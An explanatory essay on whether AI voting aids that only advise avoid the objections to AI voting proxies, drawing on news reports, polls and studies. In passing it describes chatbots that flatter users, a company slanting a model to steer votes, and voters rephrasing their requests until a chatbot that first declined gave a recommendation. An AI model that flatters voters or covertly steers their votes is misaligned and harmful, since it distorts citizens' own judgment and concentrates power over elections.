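# Do AI voting aids that only advise avoid the objections to AI voting proxies?

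## What AI voting aids do, and what is objected to AI proxies

An AI voting aid is software that helps a citizen decide how to vote. It may answer questions about candidates, summarize a ballot measure, warn that a choice conflicts with the person's stated values, or recommend a candidate. The citizen still casts the vote, whereas an AI proxy votes on the citizen's behalf without asking about each vote. Voting aids are already in use, but proxies have so far only been proposed. César Hidalgo's "augmented democracy", for example, would give each citizen a digital twin, a model of their views built to predict how they would vote. Many objections to proxies seem at first glance not to apply when a person makes the final decision.

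NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes one user, Adam Johnson, a 40-year-old graphic designer in Morgantown, West Virginia. He spent hours one September evening going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. He first had it list the races, then asked whether it was worth explaining his guiding principles, because an earlier attempt to talk politics had ended in a refusal. ChatGPT answered that it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could investigate candidates using criteria he chose. Johnson said he leans left on immigration and usually votes Republican, but votes for a Democrat or a third party if the Republican belongs to the Make America Great Again movement. For the Senate race, ChatGPT reported that Shelley Moore Capito supports stronger border enforcement. It said it had found little on Rachel Fetty Anderson's immigration views and had not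 filled the gap with generic Democratic positions.

Nobody told Johnson whom to pick, but software selected the facts and sorted them under his headings. Johnson called ChatGPT a people pleaser. Rafael Batista, who studies the behavioral effects of AI at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that a voter may come away from this kind of exchange more confident without having learned much.

### From answering questions to casting the vote

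Johnson's evening is an example of one of the more cautious designs. The table lists possible designs in order of how much the software does.

| Design | What the software does | What the citizen does | If the citizen does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Supplies facts on request | Picks the questions, weighs the answers, votes | No vote |
| Summarizing | Condenses a measure, a race or the whole ballot | Reads the summary, decides, votes | No vote |
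| Mismatch flag | Compares an intended vote with stated values and warns of a conflict | Chooses first, then keeps or changes the choice | No vote |
| Recommending | Names the option that best fits the citizen | Accepts or rejects the advice, votes | No vote |
| Pre-filled ballot | Marks the recommended votes on the ballot | Confirms or changes the marks, submits | No vote |
| Voting unless stopped | Announces its choices and casts them at a deadline | May object in time | The software votes |
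| Voting without asking | Casts votes from a model of the citizen's views | Sets up the proxy and may withdraw it | The software votes |

AI voting aids and proxies differ in what happens when the citizen does nothing. Someone who ignores a recommendation, or leaves a pre-filled ballot unopened, casts no vote, so both designs are advisory. A system that votes unless stopped is a proxy, because it casts a vote even for someone who ignores its notice. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a citizen may need only one tap to cast a pre-filled ballot. Accepting a recommended vote is ratification if the citizen examines it first and rubber-stamping if not, but an observer can't tell which happened.

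Software that recommends how to vote is older than chatbots. A voting advice application (VAA) is a questionnaire that matches a user's answers on policy to the positions of parties or candidates. AlgoSoc, a research consortium of Dutch universities, tells voters to use the Dutch VAAs StemWijzer and Kieskompas rather than a chatbot. Everyone who uses a VAA answers the same questions, and its makers compile the party positions in advance. A chatbot has no fixed questionnaire, and the user steers the conversation.

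That steering makes it hard to say which design a given chatbot belongs to. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’*, a reprint of a New York Times story from July 2026, follows several voters who used chatbots. Rikki Powers of Baltimore used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to summarize. He photographed his primary ballot, had Claude write bullet points on each candidate, checked some of the links and filled in the ballot on the spot. Mia Taylor of Los Angeles also sent Claude a picture of her ballot, but asked it whom to vote for. When it declined, she asked for progressive groups' guides and strategic options, and ended up with advice to back the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass, over a challenger, Nithya Raman. ChatGPT was similarly reluctant with a Georgia Republican, but when told to go by the candidates' voting history, it named the one it rated most libertarian.

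A chatbot's first refusal is therefore weak evidence of how the conversation will end. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races, in the last days before the midterms. A browser extension submitted questions through the users' own accounts. Some of these named one concern, such as the cost of living, and asked whom to vote for. Two AI judges found an outright recommendation in 2 of the 576 answers. But each answer was to a single scripted question with no follow-up, so the result is compatible with Erikson's *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* (2026), which describes chatbots that often disclaim voting advice and then suggest a party or candidate anyway, commonly after collecting more of the user's views.

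Some users ask for a recommendation from the start and get a thorough one. In Astral Codex Ten's *Use AI This Election*, the blogger Scott Alexander gave Claude a short sketch of his politics before the June 2026 California primary and asked for biographies, differences between candidates and advice in each race. For state superintendent of schools, Claude favored Al Muratsuchi because he had actually legislated for phonics teaching. Alexander voted for Joshua Newman, with Muratsuchi a close second. He then graded Claude's advice on ten difficult races. Claude had picked the candidate he chose in five, his second choice in three, and in two someone he disagreed with but could see the case for. These grades are weaker evidence than they look because he had read the advice before voting, so agreement could mean either that Claude had judged his preferences well or that it had persuaded him.

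### The objections to AI proxies

If Alexander had let an AI proxy cast his ballot instead, the oldest objection would be that the vote was no longer his own. A vote ought to express a citizen's judgment on the issue, whereas a proxy's vote records a prediction of that judgment. Making the prediction more accurate doesn't answer the objection, because the citizen still hasn't decided anything.

A proxy can also mispredict a person's views, because it must infer their view of a new question from their answers to old ones. It may give one strong opinion too much weight. Alexander had a mild version of this problem when Claude treated him as close to a single-issue voter because he had prominently mentioned his pro-housing politics. He noticed because he was reading the advice race by race. Someone relying on a proxy might not discover such a mistake for years, if ever.

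Proxies could also concentrate power. If millions of proxies run on one model, whoever trains the model, writes its instructions or breaks into it can change millions of votes at once without persuading any voter. Newspaper owners have long influenced elections, but their readers still had to go and vote. Erikson raises a similar objection to chatbots that only advise, arguing that an owner could promote certain parties and that, because many popular chatbots are American, the US government could use them to interfere in elections elsewhere. Erikson also criticises them for bias and for misreading voters' views. So at least two objections to proxies, error and concentrated power, have also been made against advice, and Brazil's electoral court has banned chatbot voting advice outright.

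A proxy can also be out of date, since one built from what someone said last year votes according to the opinions they held then. People change their minds during campaigns, often because an approaching vote makes them think about a subject they had ignored. Someone who is never asked to vote has less reason to reconsider, so the proxy may keep voting on opinions they might otherwise have dropped.

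Critics also fear that voters will lose civic skills. Citizens learn to read a ballot measure or judge a candidate by doing it, and they lose the habit when something does it for them. The Georgia voter, who had for years used the print newspaper to make his choices, felt "a bit lazy" after ChatGPT supplied a name. Powers cut his research from about twenty hours to one. Whether that is a loss depends on what he would otherwise have done, and Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia, pointed out in the same story that most voters were never going to spend hours on research.

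One objection to proxies is that nobody is clearly responsible for the votes they cast. The citizen can say that the software chose, and the company can say that the software followed the citizen's profile. Voters in a secret ballot owe no one an explanation, but they can hold themselves responsible for their votes, and according to this objection a proxy takes even that away.

Proxies also weaken ballot secrecy. A proxy must hold a detailed record of its owner's politics and of the vote it cast, so anyone with access to the system can learn both. An employer or a domineering relative could demand to see the settings, or to choose them. The polling booth guards against this because voters leave with no proof of how they voted. Powers happily uploaded a blank ballot but said he would never tell an AI how he voted, a secret he could not have kept from a proxy.

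### How many voters use chatbots

The Princeton project puts the share of US adults who have used AI for election information at 8% to 40%. The range is wide mostly because pollsters ask about different things.

The AP-NORC Center polled 2,140 US adults on September 24–28, 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 10% had used or planned to use it to decide whom to vote for. In a Pew survey of 5,273 adults on October 12–18, 8% said they were using chatbots for information on the 2026 elections, according to *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026). Of this group, 76% wanted candidates' positions, 71% wanted to check something they had heard, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for, according to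 the local news report *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). That 40% is about 3% of all adults, roughly a third of AP-NORC's 10%. Much of the gap probably arises because AP-NORC also counted people who only planned to use AI, and people often don't do the election research they plan.

Election Analysis' *From chatbots to the ballotbox* reports on a study of the Scottish Parliament election of May 7, 2026, by researchers at the University of Strathclyde. In that study, 7% of respondents had used a chatbot to help them decide whom to vote for, rising to 13% of those aged 16 to 24, while 71% had never used one for anything to do with the election. For the local elections held that month, Erikson cites a finding that nearly 5% of UK voters had already used a chatbot to decide and one in seven were open to it. XYZ's *When chatbots become political advisers*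 gives what appears to be the same result, that 4.5% had directly asked a chatbot whom to vote for, but lists it among the answers of people who use AI for political information. If the 4.5% refers only to those people, the share of all voters is much smaller.

The Dutch figure measures intention. Before the parliamentary election of October 2025, AlgoSoc asked 1,220 citizens how likely they were to ask ChatGPT or another AI tool for advice on candidates, parties or election issues. De León, Votta and colleagues report that 10% called it likely (17% among those under 35), 13% were unsure and 77% thought it unlikely. Erikson describes this 10% as planning to use chatbot voting advice, which is a stronger claim than the question supports, since "advice on election issues" might mean an explanation of a pension reform.

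Counts of conversations are very different. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), published on October 14, analyzed 250,000 Claude conversations from one recent week. About 0.51% of US conversations concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. That rate is rough because it represents at most about 25 conversations in the sample. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* reports a similar result from Anthropic's data for April and May. Politics was the main topic of about 0.5% of US conversations, and 3% of those ended in advice or a recommendation. That is about 0.015% of US conversations, but it includes advice on matters other than voting.

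A poll showing 3% or 10% is consistent with a log showing 0.01%, because the poll measures the share of people and the log measures the share of conversations. Someone who asked a chatbot about the ballot once counts as a "yes" in the poll, but that request is only one of their many conversations in the log. Suppose 100 chatbot users each hold ten conversations a week for the ten weeks before an election, or 10,000 in all. Pew's results imply that about 6 of the 100 would seek suggestions on how to choose. If each does so once, the share of users is 6% and the share of conversations is 0.06%. People will also make most of these requests shortly before the vote, so a sample from a week much earlier will include even fewer.

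A field experiment on an unrelated question shows the same effect with real users. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave people a chatbot instructed to bring up universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Over eight weeks, 60% of those users had at least one conversation that mentioned it. But they averaged only two or three such conversations each, about 3% of the total, while the researchers were paying them to hold at least eighty.

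The way conversations are classified widens the gap further. Johnson could truthfully tell a pollster that ChatGPT helped him decide, but someone labeling his conversation might well classify it as a request for information, since he asked for records and comparisons and the chatbot had declined to tell him how to vote.

Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of US Claude conversations on Election Day were about elections or voting, ten times the share in the October analysis. Most people still wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. Requests for help weighing the options or deciding were much more common for judicial races and ballot measures, where a voter may have no party label to go by and has often read nothing else about the choice.

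## The case that the voter's final say answers the objections

Defenders of AI voting aids can rest most of their case on the fact that the voter still makes the final decision. A voter who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar judge still has to mark the ballot, and is free to reject, argue with or ignore the chatbot's recommendation. An AI proxy, by contrast, takes over the citizen's power to decide each vote. If proxies are objectionable because they take away this power, aids that leave it with the voter should avoid the objection.

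The voter's final say has to be more than a right to step in, because a proxy can offer that too. The Canton of Geneva's *What role should artificial intelligence play in democratic processes?* describes a proposed digital twin that would vote in its owner's place. Before each vote, the twin would tell its owner how it was going to vote and why, and the owner could correct the decision or change the criteria behind it at any time. But if the owner was ill, busy or no longer reading the messages, the twin would presumably vote anyway. With an aid, no vote is cast unless the citizen casts it, and the argument is strongest when it rests on that requirement rather than on a right to object.

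### Objections that the design removes

Some objections to proxies lapse for that reason alone, however good or bad the advice is. The citizen performs the legal act of voting, so nobody has to ask whether software may exercise a person's right to vote. (Whether the vote is the citizen's own in a fuller sense is a harder question, about autonomy.)

A voter with the final say can correct for advice that is out of date. Suppose a woman tells a system in March that housing costs are her main concern, then loses her job in September. In November, a proxy built on the March conversation votes based on housing costs. An aid built on the same conversation may recommend the same candidate, but she can take her job loss into account and change her mind until she submits the ballot.

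A voter who uses an advisory aid is also responsible for the result. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, by Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, raises the concern that officials could escape blame for failed policies when nobody can tell whether a human or a machine made the final decision. A voter with an aid can't escape blame this way, because she clearly made the final decision herself. She may still complain that the chatbot got a candidate's record wrong, as she might complain about a newspaper. The paper also suggests that AI could help voters find out which parties best represent their interests, but calls it controversial to let AI systems stand in for people when the stakes are high.

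The voter's final say answers the objection about ballot secrecy nearly as well. The tool collects the voter's opinions and may record its recommendations, but it has no record of how she voted. An employer who got hold of the conversation would see the advice without knowing whether she took it. This protection is weaker if nearly everyone takes the advice.

The objections about error, concentrated power and the loss of civic skills don't disappear in this way. Defenders can only reply that a person now makes the final decision, and how much that helps depends on what the person does. Suppose a company slants a model so that it recommends candidate A to 100,000 people who would otherwise have voted for B. If the model votes on their behalf, A gains 100,000 votes. If it only advises them, A gains 20,000 votes when one person in five follows the advice, and 90,000 when nine in ten do. Having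 to persuade people constrains the company, but how much is an empirical question.

### Shortcuts that voters already use

Voters took advice long before chatbots existed. They vote for a party's whole list, or follow a union's endorsements, a newspaper's editorial or the result of an online questionnaire, and everyone accepts that they have voted. Kang (2003), in *Democratizing Direct Democracy*, calls such shortcuts heuristic cues and compares them to brand names. People reasonably decline to study politics in detail because one vote almost never decides an election. Kang argues that the average voter may learn more about a ballot measure from what Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, or Pat Robertson, the conservative preacher, thinks of it than from reading about its contents.

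A cue can be useful even to people who dislike its source. In 1991 Tom Foley, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, campaigned against a term-limits measure in Washington State that would have cut his own career short. Kang describes a study by Jeffrey Karp, which found that Foley's strongest supporters were three times as likely to vote against the measure as the people who disliked him most. The effect of Foley's advice depended on what voters thought of him, so it would be odd to say that he had cast their votes.

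How people vote without help also matters. California's Proposition 10 of 1980 would have weakened rent control. In an exit poll, 23% of voters said they wanted to protect rent control but had voted for the measure, and 54% opposed rent control but had voted against it, so more than three quarters had voted for the opposite of what they wanted. Almost any chatbot that could explain what a "yes" vote meant would have improved on that result.

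The best-known evidence that a single cue can replace a lot of study comes from another California ballot. In November 1988, the state's voters faced five initiatives on car insurance and lawyers' fees, totaling more than 26,000 words. Insurers and trial lawyers spent $82 million on the campaigns. Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, used an exit poll to find out how voters had coped. The poll asked them which proposition would do what, such as set up no-fault insurance or limit lawyers' contingency fees, and where the insurance industry, the trial lawyers and Nader stood on each. The answers let Lupia compare the votes of people who knew many of the facts with those of people who knew few, and see whether knowing the industry's position made a difference.

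Knowing the industry's position made a large difference. *Unequal Policy Knowledge Amongst Voters and its Impact on Representativeness*, an MIT course essay, summarizes the figures. Among voters who knew the industry's position, those with little factual knowledge and those with a lot were at most 3 percentage points apart in their support for any of the five measures. Among voters with little factual knowledge, those who knew the industry's position and those who didn't were 7 to 47 points apart.

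The widest gap was on Proposition 103, which the industry opposed. It was the only one of the five to pass, with 51.1% of the vote according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Election Returns*. If knowing the industry's position caused a gap of 47 points, hiding that one fact from another 3% of voters, all of whom knew few other facts, would have been enough to defeat the measure.

That "if" matters because people who knew where insurers stood may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as how closely they followed the news. Lupia's scale also gave credit for leaving a wrong option blank, so some people who were guessing counted as well informed. The pattern is still present but less striking under stricter scoring of the same answers. Poorly informed voters who knew the industry's position are then 3 to 8 points from the well-informed ones, and those who didn't know it are 11 to 36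 points away.

Lupia concluded that supplying "credible and widely accessible 'signals'" might do more for democracy than trying to educate the public. He and Mathew McCubbins made the case more generally in a book. In a press notice from Newswise (1998), they say that a reasoned choice doesn't need full information but "requires the ability to predict the consequences of actions". A chatbot that can tell anyone within seconds who is paying for a ballot campaign seems to provide just this kind of signal.

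Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins later tested the idea again, with a less encouraging result. *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy* reports their interviews with 1,002 people leaving polling places in San Diego in November 2008. The interviews were about Proposition 7, which would have made California's utilities get half their power from renewable sources by 2025. Interviewers first asked whether people favored a substantial increase in renewable power even at higher prices, and several minutes later how they had voted. As in Lupia's study, people who knew that the utilities opposed the measure voted much like people who knew facts about it. But neither group voted in line with its stated preference more often than people who knew nothing. Of those who favored the increase, 36% had voted against the measure, and of those who didn't, 12.5% had voted for it.

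Burnett and colleagues suggest that voters say "no" to protect themselves when a measure is complicated. They also concede that someone can want renewable energy and still think Proposition 7 is a bad law, so some of the apparent mistakes may have been good judgment. One question about energy policy only roughly measures what a voter wanted, which makes the study only moderate evidence against the value of cues. It does suggest that giving voters a fact or an endorsement won't always change how well they vote.

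Cues also work only when voters have some reason to trust them. Lupia (1991), in *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes*, used a mathematical model, the insurance survey and laboratory experiments to show that rational voters without credible cues can vote for the outcome they like least. The law can help make endorsements credible by punishing lies, giving people ways to check claims or making groups disclose what they spend. The utilities were a good source of cues on Proposition 7 because they knew about electricity and everyone could see what they stood to lose.

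A chatbot fits this pattern badly. A voter who hears that insurers oppose a measure can work out what that means for her premiums. She can't draw a similar conclusion from hearing that a chatbot favors it, because the chatbot has no trade or membership whose interests she knows. Defenders can reasonably reply that some tools only pass on other people's endorsements, as when Mia Taylor asked Claude for the guides of progressive groups. The cue then still comes from a group the voter can look up. When a chatbot makes the recommendation itself, she needs some other reason to trust it.

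### Reaching people whom questionnaires miss

Defenders also argue that existing help mostly reaches the voters who need it least. Official voter pamphlets are often very hard to read. A study of four states by the political scientist David Magleby, which Kang cites, found that the pamphlets required the reading level of a third-year college student. One Oregon pamphlet ran to 376 pages for 26 measures. Voting advice applications (VAAs) are much easier, but their heaviest users are young, highly educated and very interested in politics. This user profile has hardly changed as the audience has grown, according to Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*.

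They expect chatbots to reach a wider public, because people already have them in the apps they use for health or money questions. Users can type in ordinary language instead of clicking through a long survey, and can say which issues matter to them. Erikson similarly praises chatbots for answering "almost any question, anytime, without judgment". Someone who is embarrassed not to know what a state comptroller does can ask a chatbot without anyone finding out.

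Atkinson and Saproza add some evidence that these people have the most to gain. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the policy views and priorities of 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 federal election, and asked it to recommend a party to each. Following the advice would have improved the match between voter and party most for people with little formal education or little interest in politics.

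But this was a simulation, and the survey had already drawn out each person's views on taxes, immigration and climate and put them on a scale. That is much of the work that someone with little interest in politics might not do alone. The simulation shows who would benefit from asking a chatbot, but there is little evidence about who does ask. Erikson points out that young people are more likely than older people to use chatbots, but young people already use VAAs heavily. Chatbots may reach people the questionnaires miss, or they may give the same people a second tool.

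### Audits instead of a ban

Brazil's electoral court banned chatbot voting advice in March 2026. Erikson thinks the court was right to act but went too far, because a ban also takes the advice away from people who would get little help elsewhere. The alternative is to keep the advice and regulate its quality.

The proposal begins with advertising. OpenAI has been testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and a campaign could pay to have its message worked into answers. Many countries already require political advertisements to name whoever authorized them. Erikson would extend this requirement to chatbots and have them show when and how an advertiser had targeted the user. The European Union has similar rules for online platforms, and the large platforms responded by refusing all political advertising there. Erikson therefore wants governments to work out the details with the companies first.

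Companies would also have to write internal policies on voting advice, including measures to limit bias and mistakes. Independent auditors would examine the policies, the safeguards and the advice, without prescribing a "right" way to vote. Erikson would prefer a politically independent agency to oversee the audits. Canada, for example, has no suitable agency, so universities or civil society groups could do the work at first if they had funding and access to data. Alternatively, governments could require companies to hire outside auditors, as the EU already does under its Digital Services Act.

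Few voters would read an audit, so Erikson relies on journalists to report bad results, as they did when the Dutch data protection authority warned voters against using chatbots in 2025, and on companies wanting to avoid the publicity. An audit can also catch problems that no individual voter could. If a chatbot recommends the same two parties to far too many people, each user sees one plausible answer, and the slant is visible only when someone compares thousands of answers.

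A narrower tool is easier to check. Before Germany's election in February 2025, Michel Schimpf and a team of researchers launched Wahl.Chat, a chatbot that answers questions about party policy. Schimpf told Euronews (2025) that ChatGPT might draw on "a biased website", whereas his team had made sure their bot relied on party manifestos. An auditor can compare its answers with the manifestos, though manifestos don't show whether a party kept its last promises.

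Auditing the advice beforehand strengthens the case for voting aids, but it would be unnecessary if the voter's final say were enough to deal with bad advice.

### What the argument has to assume

The final say protects voters only if they notice bad advice at least some of the time. Scott Alexander could catch Claude overweighting his views on housing because he knew his own priorities. Bad advice is harder to notice in a race between two judges the voter has never heard of. An audit can reduce the number of bad recommendations, but it can't show a voter that the one on her screen is wrong for her.

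Voters must also be willing to reject advice. Someone who finds a recommendation odd but follows it anyway, because the software probably draws on more information than she has, gets no protection from her power to reject it. For the final say to answer the objections, enough voters must reject bad advice to remove much of a slanted model's effect, and they must keep doing so as the advice improves and they get used to its being right.

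Finally, the tool has to remain advisory. A company could begin with recommendations, add a pre-filled ballot for convenience, and then offer to submit it at the deadline for anyone who forgets, so that even a citizen who does nothing casts a vote.

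## The case that advice is too much influence, and the case that it is too little help

Some critics think software has too much influence over votes even when it only gives advice. Others think advice gives citizens too little help, because they still have to deal with every vote themselves.

### Influence before the vote

Anyone who advises a voter has to choose which issues to raise, which facts to mention and which options to compare. Suppose a woman agrees with candidate A on housing, transit and schools, and with candidate B on policing and taxes. A summary of all five issues puts A ahead, three to two. A summary that leaves out transit and schools puts B ahead, two to one, and every statement in it can be true. She is free to reject the conclusion, but the summary gives her no reason to. The wording of a summary could also sway her, even if the facts in it stayed the same.

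Sorota, in *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, makes this complaint about search engines. He cites a Pew study which found that when Google puts an AI summary above its results, people open far fewer links and often end their search there. Sorota argues that people who accept the first answer also accept the algorithm's selection of what is important.

Sorota expects people to defer more over time. In government offices, he writes, an algorithm's recommendation becomes the default and then the rule. The official who reviews it seldom overrides it, partly because the institution discourages disagreement and partly because the official has forgotten how to do the job unaided. One of his examples is the Dutch benefits system, where automation with little human involvement led to false fraud accusations against more than 20,000 families. No employer will penalize a voter for disagreeing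 with a chatbot, but she can still forget how to decide unaided, as the official did.

Newspaper editors also decide what their readers hear about, but all of a paper's readers see the same pages, so a rival paper or a candidate can point out what it omitted. A chatbot's answer is private and may differ between users, so nobody else is likely to notice if it leaves out issues such as transit and schools. The risk is greatest for voters who consult nothing else.

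### Keeping language models out of formal decisions

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, should be kept "well clear" of formal democratic decisions. But they think LLMs could strengthen the informal public sphere, where people look for information, argue about politics and hold their leaders to account.

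They judge each use of an LLM by how it affects six benefits of democracy. Democracy treats citizens as equals, and it lets them authorize the people who hold power over them. Taking part develops civic virtue. The losing side gets a reason to accept the result. People change their views by dealing with opponents, and a large group can draw on knowledge that no single member has.

One use they examine is an LLM that represents a citizen by predicting what that person would prefer. They think this isn't yet reliable, but set that problem aside and even grant that such a representative might follow the citizen's wishes more faithfully than politicians do. They still object that people don't develop civic virtue by handing politics to software. A model built from an initial survey also treats a person's preferences as fixed. Surveying the person again from time to time would solve part of this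 problem, but the person still wouldn't have met anyone who disagreed with them.

Lazar and Manuali also argue that people who lose a vote need a procedure they can follow and challenge. A majority count meets that need because anyone can understand it, but nobody can retrace how a neural network reached its output. This objection is strong against using an LLM to merge everyone's opinions into one decision, but weaker against proxies that each fill in one ballot, because officials can count those ballots as openly as any others. The objections about civic virtue and changing one's mind carry more weight against such proxies.

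Most voting aids seem permissible on Lazar and Manuali's view. They welcome LLMs that translate or simplify text, or that give people complex personal advice they can't easily get from government websites. A chatbot that answers a voter's questions at home or summarizes her ballot does this kind of work. Recommendations are probably permissible too, since the state has no part in them.

A mismatch flag is informal if it appears in an app the night before the election. It is harder to classify if it appears on the voting machine after the voter has marked her choice, because it is then part of the official procedure, as an AI summary printed on the ballot would be. The pre-filled ballot is the hardest design to classify, because the software produces a completed vote but leaves the last step to the citizen. Systems that vote unless stopped, or without asking, are on the forbidden side. Lazar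 and Manuali concede in a footnote that there is "no bright line" between the informal and formal spheres. They advise researchers who have a choice to improve informal politics and leave the formal institutions alone.

This line only partly answers the worry about influence, because it depends on where the software's output goes, while the worry is about how the voter makes up her mind. An informal, private conversation can settle her vote completely, and a pre-filled ballot may have no effect on someone who checks every mark. A voter who accepts recommendations at home without scrutiny also develops little civic virtue and meets no opponents, so advice can deprive her of some of the same benefits as a proxy would.

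Lazar and Manuali also put little trust in confirmation. They criticize projects that have an LLM restate people's views and rely on the participants to approve the result. In one of these, 84% of participants said the statement assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Lazar and Manuali reply that people might be pickier if more were at stake, and that they might have preferred statements they weren't shown. A voter who approves a recommendation is in the same position, since we can't tell from her approval what she would have made of options and facts she never saw.

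### What proxies were meant to add

Few people take part when they get more chances to vote, a problem that proxies were meant to solve and that advice leaves mostly untouched. Hidalgo's FAQ, *Augmented Democracy*, gives two examples. Madrid let residents decide how to spend €30 million in one round, yet in a city of millions only a few proposals ever got more than a few dozen votes. In Chile, citizens have been able to give their views on Senate bills through Senador Virtual for more than a decade, but each bill gets only a few thousand votes. People could already vote in both cases, so Hidalgo blames their "limited time and cognitive bandwidth".

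His digital twin would predict how its owner would vote on each bill before the national legislature. The owner supplies the data voluntarily and can withdraw it at any time. It includes active data, such as answers to questionnaires, and passive data, such as the owner's newspaper reading, purchases and social media activity. An algorithm combines these data with information about the bill to predict the owner's vote. It could also show which parts of the bill the owner would probably dislike, and which data led to the prediction. When the prediction is wrong, the owner corrects the twin, and the correction becomes new data.

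Owners would choose the algorithm from an open marketplace and could switch whenever they liked. Hidalgo would also keep each person's data in a separate store. He wants the system to resemble email, which many organizations run, more than Facebook, which one company controls. He admits that such a system is harder to update and improve.

Hidalgo writes that a twin can either advise a person, by "providing information to support a decision", or vote for them, by "making decisions on behalf of that person". He compares the amount of delegation to a dial, which a society could set so that twins handle one decision in a million or most decisions.

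Writing in about 2019, Hidalgo wanted to start with only unofficial experiments. The twins' decisions would have no legal force, and only their owners would see them. The public would see totals, such as the predicted support for a bill in each region, which Hidalgo hoped would start debates. He thought the technology wasn't ready, and said that neither the Alexa nor the social robot, Jibo, that he had at home did its job reliably.

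Language models have since made the prediction step much more practical. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a doctoral thesis that includes joint work with Hidalgo, tested it on 267 volunteers who had made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies from the candidates' programs during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Gudiño-Rosero trained several models on data from half of the volunteers, then used them to predict the other half's choices from traits such as age, education and political orientation. The models were right about 70% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were more accurate for liberals and graduates than for other people. A current twin that its owner had been correcting for a year would probably do better, because these models are now old and weren't given any earlier choices by the people they were predicting.

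Gudiño-Rosero nevertheless doesn't recommend leaving decisions to twins. People who trust their twins may stop trying to understand what they are voting for, which the thesis calls "political deskilling". Gudiño-Rosero also writes that human involvement should go beyond "a final approval step", so approving a pre-filled ballot with a tap wouldn't be enough.

*AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, describes a more flexible kind of proxy. It need not consult its owner when their past votes and conversations make their position clear, but it asks when their position is unclear. It could also have them vote directly on the issues they care about most. Owners would decide how often it contacted them. It could predict their answer to a new question and then check with them, so that they learned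 how far to trust it. With this help, people could vote on hundreds of ballot items, and the choices could go beyond yes and no. Schneier and Sanders consider an AI that casts the votes far more speculative than one that helps people decide.

Schneier and Sanders also warn that people's ability to take part in democracy may weaken. They take from Aristotle the view that people form their preferences through education, discussion and debate, so people don't have a finished set of opinions for an AI to discover. They think we might accept forgetting how to drive once cars drive themselves, but probably not forgetting how to govern ourselves. They suggest that we may decide to let AI help us deliberate and build consensus, "but nothing more".

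Their warning is hard to reconcile with a proxy that doesn't consult its owner when the answer is clear. A proxy will be most confident on questions where its owner has been most consistent, so the owner would never see those questions again. A man who has always voted against school taxes would hear nothing about the next one, even if his grandchildren had just started school. *AI Has a Democracy Problem*, a review of Schneier and Sanders's book, objects that preferences "are formed in the process of governance, not just counted".

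Advice does least for people who don't vote at all. In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) simulated an AI that votes in their place. They gave language models the profiles of real voters from three US presidential elections and from a 2023 vote on city projects in Aarau, Switzerland, and compared the models' choices with the voters' own. The match for individual voters was 84.5% in the two-way US races but only about 6% on the real Aarau ballots, which listed 33 projects.

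The winning projects matched much better than the individual ballots did, especially under counting rules designed to represent voters proportionally. Under the rule that Aarau used, cheap projects need little support, so they tend to win regardless of who votes. The researchers then removed the ballots of people with traits common among abstainers, such as little interest in politics, and had AI vote in their place. Some of the projects that had lost when those ballots were removed then won again. But these people had actually voted, and real abstainers may be harder to predict. A close match in the winning projects also does little for a citizen whose own AI ballot is mostly wrong.

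Majumdar and colleagues don't advocate replacing people who choose to abstain. A later article, *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (Pournaras, 2025), describes an AI representative as software that advises a voter or makes "(approved)" choices for them. If the voter has to approve each choice, the software doesn't raise turnout among people who never open the app.

### Saving time or checking the advice

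The two criticisms create a dilemma, because advice protects a voter from bad influence only if she checks it, and checking takes up the time she hoped to save. Suppose a city asks its citizens to vote 200 times a year. If a voter spends 15 minutes on each recommendation, enough to read the proposal and the case against it, she needs 50 hours, more than a full working week. If she spends 30 seconds on each, she needs only 1 hour and 40 minutes, but she can read little more than the title and the recommendation. Whoever controls the adviser then has nearly as much power over her votes as if it were a proxy. Even 15 minutes of checking may protect her less than expected because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it.

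This problem is much smaller in current elections. Even the 26 measures in the Oregon pamphlet would take only six and a half hours at 15 minutes each. The problem becomes serious when citizens vote on hundreds of questions, as Hidalgo, Schneier and Sanders imagine. It is therefore a stronger objection to a new kind of democracy that relies on AI advice than to using a chatbot before an ordinary election.

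Defenders of advice can reply that she only has to study the few votes out of 200 that matter most to her and can glance at the rest, much as some large investors do with shareholder votes.

| What she does | Votes checked for 15 minutes | Votes given 30 seconds | Time per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks everything | 200 | 0 | 50 hours |
| Glances at everything | 0 | 200 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Checks the 20 that matter most | 20 | 180 | 6 hours 30 minutes |
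| Checks those 20 and 10 others at random | 30 | 170 | 8 hours 55 minutes |

A proxy that consulted her on the same 20 votes would take five hours of her time a year, only 90 minutes less than an aid, and the aid lets her see every vote before she casts it.

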